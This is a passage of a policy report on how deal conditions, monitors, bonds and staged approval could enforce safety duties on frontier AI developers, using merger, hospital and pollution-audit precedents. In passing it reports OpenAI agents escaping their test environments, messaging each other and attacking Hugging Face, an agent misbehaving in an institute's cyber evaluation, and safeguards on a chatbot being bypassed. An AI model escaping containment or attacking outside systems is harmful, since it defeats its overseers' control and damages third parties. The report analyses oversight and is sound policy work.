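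| East Anglia | 27 European mergers, same method | Prices rose 0.6 percent with a remedy and 5.1 percent without one | Does not separate structural from behavioural remedies |
| Italy | 147 remedies in 24 mergers, 2007–2017; agency records and a survey of firms that bought divested assets | Companies asked to revise nearly 30 percent of behavioural remedies, and the authority agreed more than half the time | Did not measure the effect of behavioural remedies on competition |

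The FTC and Kwoka disagree about behavioural conditions, and both rely on very small samples. FTC staff judged all four behavioural remedies in their case studies successful, but even if such remedies worked only half the time, four out of four would succeed by chance in one sample out of sixteen. Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* also started with only four behavioural cases, along with six divestitures, according to Vita (2018). Vita, an FTC economist, objects that some of these cases date from the 1970s and that, without margins of error, the price rises Kwoka reports might be noise. Kwoka replies that the FTC's study also has methodological defects. Neither study can reliably show whether behavioural conditions work worse than divestitures, or by how much.

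A price rise also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, or that the promise was useless. Agencies impose conditions on the mergers that worry them most. If a merger would have raised prices by 20 percent and a condition held the rise to 13 percent, the condition helped, but the 13 percent rise would still count against remedies in Kwoka's average.

Kwoka's explanation is more convincing than his numbers. When a merging company sells a factory to a rival, the rival will compete because that is how it makes money, and the agency can stop watching. A behavioural condition leaves the company in control of the business but requires it to act against its own interest. The company will look for ways around the rule, and it knows far more about its business than the agency does. A duty to delay a profitable AI model for testing has the same problem.

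Structural remedies can fail too. In the FTC's study, every sale of a complete, running business succeeded, but only about 70 percent of sales of selected assets did. In Italy, companies finished only 17 of 73 structural remedies by the deadline. The Italian authority often settled which shops or branches a company had to sell only after clearing the merger, "when the incentives of the merging parties change". This directly supports the view that an authority's leverage falls at closing.

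Behavioural conditions can also weaken without any breach. If the Italian authority granted a little over half of the requests for revision, it relaxed or dropped roughly one behavioural remedy in six. Some of those changes were surely sensible, because markets change, but revision usually favours the company. Salop's *Modifying Merger Consents* (2016) points out that American companies can already ask for relief when circumstances change, and proposes letting agencies tighten a remedy that turns out to be too weak.

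### Comcast and NBCUniversal

In January 2011 the FCC and the Justice Department let Comcast, the largest American cable company, take control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network and many cable channels. They feared that Comcast would favour its own channels and withhold programmes from online rivals, so they attached conditions to the deal. Most were behavioural, meaning that they governed how Comcast ran its business, and the main ones lasted about seven years.

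One condition required Comcast to sell broadband without a television package for $49.95 a month. The FCC then investigated whether Comcast was marketing the offer properly. Comcast settled in 2012 by paying $800,000 and extending the offer for a year. The payment was trivial for a company with more than $60 billion in annual revenue. The extension was a better response because it gave customers more time to get the offer they had missed.

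Under another condition, if Comcast grouped news channels together by channel number, it had to include independent ones. Bloomberg Television complained in June 2011 that Comcast was leaving it out. FCC staff largely agreed in May 2012, but Comcast appealed within the agency, and the commissioners did not uphold the decision until September 2013. By then the dispute had lasted almost a third of the condition's term, even though anyone with a Comcast subscription could check the channel numbers.

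Comcast also had to offer cheap broadband to poor families for three years, which appears to have been the most successful condition of all. It kept the programme, Internet Essentials, going long after the obligation ended. But the merger review may have delayed it. Comcast's chief lobbyist, David Cohen, told the *Washington Post* in 2012 that he had held the programme back because he thought it would appeal to the FCC's chairman as a voluntary commitment. An AI developer can likewise postpone a planned evaluation and then offer it to a regulator as a concession.

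The evidence in this case comes largely from complaints, so it doesn't show how often the conditions were followed. Bloomberg noticed a breach because it was losing viewers, and it had lawyers to pursue the matter. Breaches that hurt nobody with a similar motive may never have been discovered.

### T-Mobile and Sprint

The Justice Department tried something more ambitious when T-Mobile bought Sprint, which cut the number of national mobile networks from four to three. It recruited the satellite television company Dish to build a fourth. Under the terms reported in *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019), Dish would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost Mobile brand and 9.3 million customers, and $3.6 billion for radio spectrum. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. Dish also promised the FCC that its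 5G network would cover 70 percent of the population by June 2023, and faced a penalty of up to $2.2 billion if it failed.

This looked like a well-designed remedy, with a numerical coverage target, a deadline and a large penalty. The settlement also had a monitoring trustee, whom the department was seeking to replace in April 2025, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Deutsche Telekom AG et al*. Dish reported that it had reached the coverage target on time. *FCC chairman helps AT&T cement dominance with $23 billion spectrum deal* reports that Charlie Ergen, the chairman of Dish's parent company EchoStar, maintains that it met all the FCC's construction milestones.

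But coverage did not bring in customers. EchoStar had about 7.5 million wireless subscribers at the end of 2025, according to the FCC (2026), fewer than Dish had agreed to take over from Sprint. Dish never bought the $3.6 billion of spectrum, even though the U.S. Department of Justice supported extending its option to April 2024. According to Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*, the FCC opened an inquiry in May 2025 into how EchoStar was using its spectrum, and the company agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for more than $40 billion to avoid a possible bankruptcy. Its subsidiary Dish Wireless still filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026.

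Two weeks later a federal judge released EchoStar from its duty to run a network, according to Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026). The Justice Department itself had requested the release because it saw no way for EchoStar to continue as a network operator. Boost Mobile now leases capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile, and SpaceX has discussed buying it (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*).

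Economists still argue about whether the merger hurt consumers. Crandall and Hazlett (2025), in *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, examined prices, investment, service quality and profits and concluded that consumers gained. Total Telecom's *US mobile customers harmed by T-Mobile's Sprint purchase, according to report* describes a comparison of prices across countries by the consultancy Rewheel, which concluded that American prices stopped falling or fell more slowly after the merger. No one can observe what prices would have been if Sprint had stayed independent. The remedy is much less disputed. Crandall and Hazlett, who defend the merger, see no plausible benefit to competition from Dish's network, and Warren and Casar, two Democrats in Congress who opposed the merger, also think the remedy failed.

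T-Mobile itself made simpler promises, including one to keep offering the same or better price plans for three years. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that several senators complained of price increases after some of the merger commitments expired. A company can fully keep a time-limited promise and still do what the regulator feared as soon as it ends.

### Blue Cross of California

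Charity law has produced one clear success, which involved money. In 1993 the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a commercial subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued at first that it did not have to give anything to charity because the nonprofit still existed and still controlled the company, a structure similar to OpenAI's after 2025.

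California's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, disagreed, and consumer groups and legislators pressed it to hold out. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion and transferred more than $3 billion in assets to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Both still fund health care in the state. The condition worked because the department could value the shares, the transfer happened once, and the foundations had their own boards and lawyers to protect the money.

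The transfer did not control how the insurer behaved afterwards. Leemore Dafny (2019) studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers that became for-profit companies in 28 local markets across eleven states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. The study compares markets over time, so other changes could explain part of the increase. Still, it suggests that a charity can receive full value for its assets while the business it used to run becomes less charitable. OpenAI's nonprofit could likewise become very rich without making the company's models any safer.

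### Hospital sales

California has tried harder to control how buyers run nonprofit hospitals after a sale. Since the late 1990s, most such sales have needed the attorney general's consent, which often comes with conditions that last five to ten years or more. A buyer may have to keep an emergency department open, accept patients on public insurance and spend a minimum amount on free care for the poor. It must report on its compliance every year.

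Under the rule on free care, a hospital that spends less than the minimum typically has to pay the difference to a local health charity. The hospital therefore saves nothing by falling short, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove bad faith or ask a judge to choose a penalty. When the Affordable Care Act reduced the number of uninsured patients, several hospitals asked the attorney general to lower their minimums, which suggests that they couldn't simply ignore the requirement.

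Conditions that require a hospital to stay open are harder to enforce. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved the sale of six struggling Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare, a commercial chain, on strict conditions. Prime withdrew, calling them too onerous. Later that year an investment firm took over management of the hospitals, also subject to conditions, and renamed the group Verity, which went bankrupt in 2018. The bankruptcy judge let Santa Clara County buy two of the hospitals free of conditions that the attorney general's office wanted to keep. When a buyer for the other four withdrew, St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles closed in January 2020, before its conditions expired.

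The conditions may still have helped, because the hospitals were losing money before the sale and some might have closed years earlier without them. Nobody seems to have compared Californian hospitals sold under conditions with similar ones sold without them. The best national evidence is Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), which compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals improved their finances, with no clear change in death rates or in the share of poor patients they treated. But the study does not separate hospitals with conditions from those without, so it can't show whether conditions prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent.

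A Massachusetts case shows how such promises can fail. In 2010 the investment firm Cerberus bought a group of hospitals there and named it Steward. The state's attorney general monitored it for about five years. In 2016, after the monitoring had ended, Steward sold the hospitals' land and buildings for more than $1 billion and began paying rent on them. It went bankrupt in 2024, and two of its Massachusetts hospitals closed that summer.

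In North Carolina, the hospital company HCA bought the nonprofit Mission Health in 2019 and promised to keep certain services for ten years. An independent monitor repeatedly found no breach. But in December 2023 the state's attorney general sued over emergency and cancer care, and a few weeks later federal inspectors found that conditions at the main hospital put patients in immediate jeopardy. HCA argued in part that the contract required it to provide the services but did not set a standard of quality. A monitor can confirm that an emergency department is open without learning whether patients wait too long. Similarly, an AI developer could meet a condition to run a list of safety tests even if it ran them badly.

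### Environmental checks on Chinese listings

The closest precedent for a safety condition on a stock market listing is an environmental check that China used from 2003 to 2014. Companies in the country's most polluting industries had to pass it before they could sell shares. Officials examined a company's permits, emissions and past violations. They could refuse approval, or let the company proceed if it promised to fix particular problems later.

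The environment ministry later rechecked companies that had passed, and in May 2010 it publicly criticised eleven listed companies for failing to fix problems on time. One was Zijin Mining, which had raised about 10 billion yuan in Shanghai two years earlier. That July, acidic waste from a Zijin copper plant leaked into the Ting River and killed about 1,900 tonnes of fish. A court fined the company 30 million yuan, or 0.3 percent of what it had raised.

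The follow-up shows that some companies did not keep their promises once they had investors' money, and that public criticism did not correct Zijin's faults in time. But the ministry named the worst cases, so its list doesn't show how many companies complied or whether pollution fell overall. To measure the effect on pollution, researchers would need to compare applicants' emissions with those of similar companies that never applied, from well before the check until several years after listing. They would also have to allow for companies that cut production just before an inspection. Good evidence of this kind seems to be lacking, so it is uncertain whether the checks reduced pollution, even temporarily.

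China ended the checks in October 2014 and left companies mainly responsible for disclosing their own environmental records. To secure lasting improvements, an authority would have needed some power over companies after they listed, such as control over their next sale of shares.

### Which conditions companies keep

Conditions weren't assigned to companies at random and each case has its own history, but the cases suggest that companies are more likely to keep a promise that outsiders can measure, and that the measure has to be close to the authority's real aim. Dish's coverage target was precise, but it measured radio masts, while the department wanted competition. The minimum spending on free care was a better target because the money itself was most of the benefit.

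A monitor helps only if it has a reason to be honest. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly chose some of 473 factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But it is much stronger evidence than any merger case, and it bears directly on AI evaluators whom developers choose and pay.

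Money that a company has handed over is more reliable than a threat to fine it later. The foundations in California had their shares from the start. EchoStar's promise to run a network became worthless once the company could not afford one, because a regulator gains little by fining a failing business. When the FCC approved EchoStar's spectrum sales in May 2026, it required $2.4 billion in a protected account for companies that EchoStar owed money. That was less than the $3.5 billion that a single tower company, Crown Castle, says Dish owes it.

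Short-term conditions are easier to keep and to check. The Italian authority spent an average of 27.7 months monitoring compliance, and several years in some cases. As an agency accumulates conditions, each one gets less attention. CFIUS, for example, had 234 agreements but made only 40 site visits in a year. Britain's CMA reviewed 37 old remedies in 2025 and released the companies from all of them after nobody objected (*Strategic review of merger remedies 2025*, 2025). But short-term conditions protect people only briefly, as they did T-Mobile's customers, so the right length depends on how long the danger lasts.

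Kwoka (2026) remains sceptical of remedies, especially behavioural ones, but Britain has become more willing to accept them. The CMA let Vodafone merge with Three after they promised to invest £11 billion in their network over eight years and cap some prices for three years, according to Baker McKenzie's *Antitrust authorities open path for more merger remedies* (2026). It is too early to judge the result. Kwoka and the CMA largely agree on where behavioural conditions have the best chance of working. Under its revised guidance, the CMA looks for a regulator or trustee to monitor the conditions and for a transparent or stable market, as A&O Shearman's *A more flexible approach* explains. Kwoka's list includes outside monitors, simple products and technology that doesn't change too quickly.

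### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Frontier AI fails most of these criteria. Models are complicated, and outsiders can't see how a developer tests them. The technology also changes within months. A seven-year promise about channel numbers still made sense in its last year, but a list of tests written for one model may miss the main danger of the next. If the attorneys general had required OpenAI in October 2025 to test for help with biological weapons, the company could have complied fully and still let its agents escape the following July. Conditions on AI developers therefore need to be revised more often than those in most industries, and the Italian experience suggests that developers will use the revisions to ask for weaker conditions.

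Complaints will also be less useful for enforcing AI safety conditions. Bloomberg could see that Comcast hadn't grouped its channel with other news channels, and a patient can see that an emergency room has closed, but nobody outside an AI developer can see that it skipped a test. Hugging Face could detect the attack on its systems, but not the missing safeguards behind it. This is another reason to put monitors inside the developer.

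It is very hard to learn whether a condition works when the harm it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose that each developer has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and that a condition halves it. If officials watched ten developers for five years, they would see no accident about 36 percent of the time without the condition and about 61 percent of the time with it, so they could learn very little from a clean record. Kwoka could compare prices, which change every month. Officials overseeing AI would have to measure intermediate steps, such as how many dangerous faults the evaluators found and how many the developer fixed before release. These measures are useful only if finding and fixing faults makes an accident less likely, which is uncertain.

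The evidence on structural and financial conditions applies better to AI. A regulator can confirm that a developer has paid in advance for five years of outside testing, just as California could confirm that the foundations had received their shares. The Gujarat experiment should also apply fairly well, because evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract have the same reason to be lenient as auditors who depend on a factory. But a pollution inspector can recheck a reading with a second instrument, while two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

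Of the problems that hospital deal conditions have run into, bankruptcy is the one AI regulators have most reason to plan for. If a developer that depends on investors' money failed, its model weights would probably be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want the highest price for them. A buyer would pay more for weights that came without a duty to test or restrict the model. The judge in the Verity case let a county take over hospitals free of earlier conditions. That county intended to keep treating patients, but a buyer of model weights might have no similar intention to keep the model safe.

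## Writing a safety condition that can be enforced

Imagine that a large technology company agrees to buy a frontier developer for $40 billion. The buyer plans to run the developer's models in its own data centres, replace the board and bring the next release forward. Imagine also that a statute, unlike any now in force in the United States, requires an authority's consent and lets it attach safety conditions. The authority and the two companies could agree on these five:

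1. Before the developer releases a major model or puts it to work internally, an evaluator chosen by the authority will have full access to it for thirty days. The developer will wait until it has fixed every serious fault and the evaluator has retested the model.
2. The developer will report any event on an agreed list within 72 hours of detecting it, whether or not it understands the cause.
3. The developer will keep unreleased model weights on named, isolated systems, log every copy and meet a stated level of security.
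4. Three directors with no shares or other jobs in either company will form a safety committee with at least ten full-time staff. No major model will go out without the committee's written approval.
5. The developer will follow the safety framework attached to the agreement. It will give sixty days' notice before it removes, narrows or makes optional any commitment in it.

The table sets out how each condition would work, with illustrative penalties.

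| Condition | What the deal changes | Evidence and inspector | Duration | Penalty | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The buyer wants earlier releases | Test results and access records; the evaluator | Five years | $600 million per unevaluated release | A technical body revises the test list every six months |
| Incident reports | Escaped agents could reach the buyer's network | System logs; a monitor inside the company | Five years | $5 million for each day of delay | The authority adds new kinds of event after serious accidents |
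| Weight security | Weights move to the buyer's data centres | Access logs and staged thefts; a security firm | Until the developer releases or deletes the weights | Up to $1 billion, and return of the weights to the old site | The required level rises with the model's capabilities |
| Safety committee | The buyer can replace the board | Votes, minutes and payroll; the monitor | While the buyer controls the developer | No major releases while a seat is empty | Yearly review of staff numbers |
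| Framework | The buyer can substitute weaker rules | Comparison with the attached copy; the authority | Five years | The old wording still binds, plus $5 million a day | The developer can strengthen it at any time |

The requirement to report incidents has the weakest connection to the deal, because the developer would have accidents even if the deal didn't happen. The authority would have to show that connecting the two companies' systems makes an accident more harmful.

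### Where vague wording fails

The first condition depends on what counts as a major model. If the agreement left the term undefined, the developer could split one large advance into several updates and call each one minor. A good definition would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any update that does much better than the last evaluated version on a set of dangerous tasks. It should also cover models that only the company's staff use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while their models were still unreleased.

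The evaluation also needs a completion date. On 3 December 2026 the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor had no access to a model until the following summer.

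The most important detail in an incident-reporting requirement is when the reporting period starts. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but made no new rules. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff noticed as early as May that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board. The staff did not understand the significance of this, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A duty to report "serious incidents promptly" might not have applied until then. If the requirement had listed agents communicating outside their test environment as a reportable incident, a report would have been due in May.

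A long list of reportable events will produce many reports of harmless ones, so the first notice should be short, with a full account required only if the authority asks for it. California faces the same problem with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk.

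A promise of "industry-leading security" for model weights is hard to test, because outsiders don't know what the rest of the industry does. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states at the fifth. The agreement could require level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders, at closing and level 4 eighteen months later. A security firm would then try to steal a dummy file stored beside the weights. If it succeeded, the authority would learn about the weakness without the weights being stolen.

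The safety committee needs staff and information as well as a veto. The OpenAI memorandum preserved a committee that can halt releases but set no minimum number of staff. Under this agreement, employees would also have to tell the committee within two days when a safeguard failed. If written approval is required, the company gains nothing by leaving committee seats empty. The companies in the White House accord promised much less, since they will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January.

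Lawyers often write that a company will follow a policy "as amended from time to time". If the fifth condition used those words, the developer could delete a commitment and still comply. Attaching a dated copy of the policy prevents this. The agreement should also state that changing "will" to "may" counts as weakening, and that a weaker second document does not replace the first.

A framework can also become inadequate because nobody updates it. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to review the text at least once a year and to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old, and OpenAI had designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without adding those safeguards, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow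 its training in the meantime. The fifth condition could address this by barring further training of a model at a given danger level until the framework contains safeguards for that level.

If the test list can change, a hostile official could use a revision to make new demands on the developer. The agreement should allow the technical body to change which dangers the evaluators look for, but not to extend the thirty days or add subjects such as the model's political opinions.

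### Who could judge compliance

Deal regulators mostly employ lawyers, economists and accountants. The FTC had a budget of about $426 million in fiscal 2024, but few of its staff could judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was sound. The people with those skills work at much smaller bodies, chiefly the American testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

CAISI is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked it to report informally to a White House office.

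The centre may get more money. NIST, its parent agency, plans to increase the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June a House committee advanced his bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Hiring would still be difficult because federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even to average AI specialists, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

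Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). One of the institute's teams got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and shared the results with the company, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has expertise that deal regulators lack, but it does not have their power and cannot order a company to fix what it finds.

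The agreement should hold the evaluator to the same isolation rules as the developer, because testing can itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's own routine cyber evaluations, and in October it described changes to the security of its tests.

A technical body could advise a deal regulator much as security agencies already advise the FCC. When an applicant for certain licences has significant foreign owners, the FCC refers the case to a group of agencies known as Team Telecom. The FCC often approves the application only if the applicant signs an agreement with those agencies. In the AI acquisition, the authority would send its adviser factual questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen and whether its safeguards prevent that. The adviser would run the tests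 and give the developer a few days to correct factual errors. The authority would then decide in writing whether the developer had met the condition, and a court could see which findings it had relied on.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for the federal testing scheme. In that scheme, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres are allowed to do little outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

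They do depend on the government, which could pressure them to change or withhold their findings. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A five-year agreement will probably outlast the administration that signed it. The agreement should name a second adviser, perhaps the British institute or an accredited private evaluator, to take over if the first fails to report within thirty days.

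### Monitors, bonds and staged approval

Public bodies cannot watch a developer every day, so the authority would also need an independent monitor inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at level 4. The paper treats level 1 as the best current practice and recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 involves more confidential information and an examination of the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The authority should therefore require level 2 by name, although a determined developer could still deceive the monitor.

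Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. In the acquisition, an evaluation would lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave it powerful new tools. To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The authority could go further by choosing the monitor itself and paying it from a fund that the buyer fills before closing, an approach supported by the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors.

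However, an independent monitor is not necessarily competent. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A monitor can confirm that the developer ran an agreed test more reliably than it can confirm that the test would reveal every danger.

A *performance bond* is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if a company breaks its obligations. American coal companies must normally post one before they start mining. The regulator can release up to 60 percent after the company has refilled and reshaped the land, and the rest as plants grow back. An AI authority could release part of a bond after each year of compliance.

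The main advantage of a bond is that the authority can collect quickly. If a new model earns $10 million a day, the developer gains $300 million by skipping the thirty-day evaluation. Everyone would notice the release, but if the authority had only a 50 percent chance of winning a fine in court, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter the developer. If an arbitrator could order the bank to pay within two weeks, and the authority's chance of collecting rose to 90 percent, a bond of about $333 million would be enough. The statute should expressly authorise such amounts, because American courts can refuse to enforce a contractual sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss.

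The coal industry also shows how bonds can fail. Some states let large mining companies guarantee their own clean-up costs. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which left regulators with guarantees from insolvent companies. The developer's bond should therefore come from a bank with no stake in the deal. Even then, the bond could deter a breach but would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

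With *staged approval*, the authority would keep some of its leverage after the first closing. The buyer might pay $24 billion for a first block of shares but take no control of the board, the model weights or release decisions. Six months later, if the developer had passed an outside evaluation and the security firm's attempted theft had failed, the buyer could pay the other $16 billion and combine the businesses. Competition agencies already order some merging companies to keep their businesses separate for a time. Because $16 billion of the sellers' payment would depend on the tests, they would have a strong reason to fix faults but also a reason to hide them, so the evaluator should report directly to the authority.

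Staging has drawbacks too. Key researchers may leave during six months of uncertainty, and a buyer that can't be sure of the second stage will offer less. The authority loses its leverage after the last stage, so duties that continue after that still need a bond.

### Safety terms in private financing

Investors and lenders can write similar duties into contracts without a new statute. A lender could withhold the next part of a loan until an evaluator reports, require notice of incidents within 72 hours, and demand early repayment after a serious breach. Banks that have adopted the Equator Principles already require environmental assessments for large infrastructure projects and write environmental duties into the loan contracts. Such contracts could also cover funding rounds that no public authority reviews.

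Small financial incentives would probably achieve little. Some companies pay a slightly higher interest rate if they miss an environmental target. On a $10 billion loan, an extra 0.05 percentage points costs $5 million a year, while the developer in the example gains $300 million from one early release. The power to withhold the next $2 billion would matter far more.

However, a lender mainly wants to be repaid. If a safety delay would make the developer miss an interest payment, the lender may quietly waive the condition so that the release can go ahead. People whom the model might harm are not parties to the contract and normally cannot object. To address this, the lender could promise in the contract to publish every waiver, or give the outside evaluator the right to veto waivers.

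Insurers have a better reason to care about accidents because they pay for them, up to the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that offered such cover might insist on an audit. But it would care less about losses above the policy limit, which the worst disasters would cause.

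### Conditions compared with general law

The best argument for attaching conditions to a deal is that they can take effect at closing and be tailored to one company's weaknesses, while general law is slower. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before Congress. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. But apart from emergency powers, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a developer that releases a major model every three months would release six. Legislators could also learn from the conditions on one deal which tests find real faults before imposing those tests on everyone.

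The main arguments for a general law are that it would cover more developers and treat them equally. The five conditions would bind one developer, while its competitors could release their models without waiting. If each evaluation delayed a release by the full thirty days, the delays could cost a developer with four releases a year $1.2 billion annually, and some of its customers would move to companies that test less. A general law would also reach self-funded developers such as Google and Meta.

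General law is moderately more durable than an agreement. A new attorney general could release the company from an agreement with a letter, whereas repealing a statute requires the legislature to act. The authority can narrow the difference by having a court adopt the agreement as an order, so that a judge must approve any change. State laws are also spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in state legislation, including a bill in Michigan. Congress could override all these laws at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three federal bills would displace stronger state laws. A statute also provides no protection if officials decline to enforce it.

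Deal conditions are more open to political misuse than general law, which is public and applies to everyone. An official can choose which company to target, when, and what to demand, often in private. Some general laws would also give officials great power. For example, the MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. An authority could reduce the risk of misuse by publishing a standard list of deal conditions in advance and promising to ask for nothing else, but it would then be less able to tailor conditions to a particular company.

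Combining the two approaches would avoid some of these problems. A statute could make a change of control trigger a check on whether the developer is meeting its existing duties. Both companies would notify the authority sixty days before closing. An outside auditor would then spend thirty days comparing the published framework with the tests the developer actually ran, its incident reports with its system logs, and its promised security with its access records. The deal could not close until the developer had corrected any serious breach.

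Such a check would add the verification that SB 53 lacks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The authority would not have to prove that the deal made the models more dangerous, because the statute would make compliance part of the review. The authority would also have little room to invent political demands, because the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed existing law and kept its own published promises.

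A developer that had promised very little would pass easily, so the legislature would still need to set minimum standards for the frameworks. It could also require the same audit of every large developer every two years, and a change of control would only bring the next audit forward. Developers that never merge would then be audited too, and restructuring a deal to avoid review would at most delay the audit.
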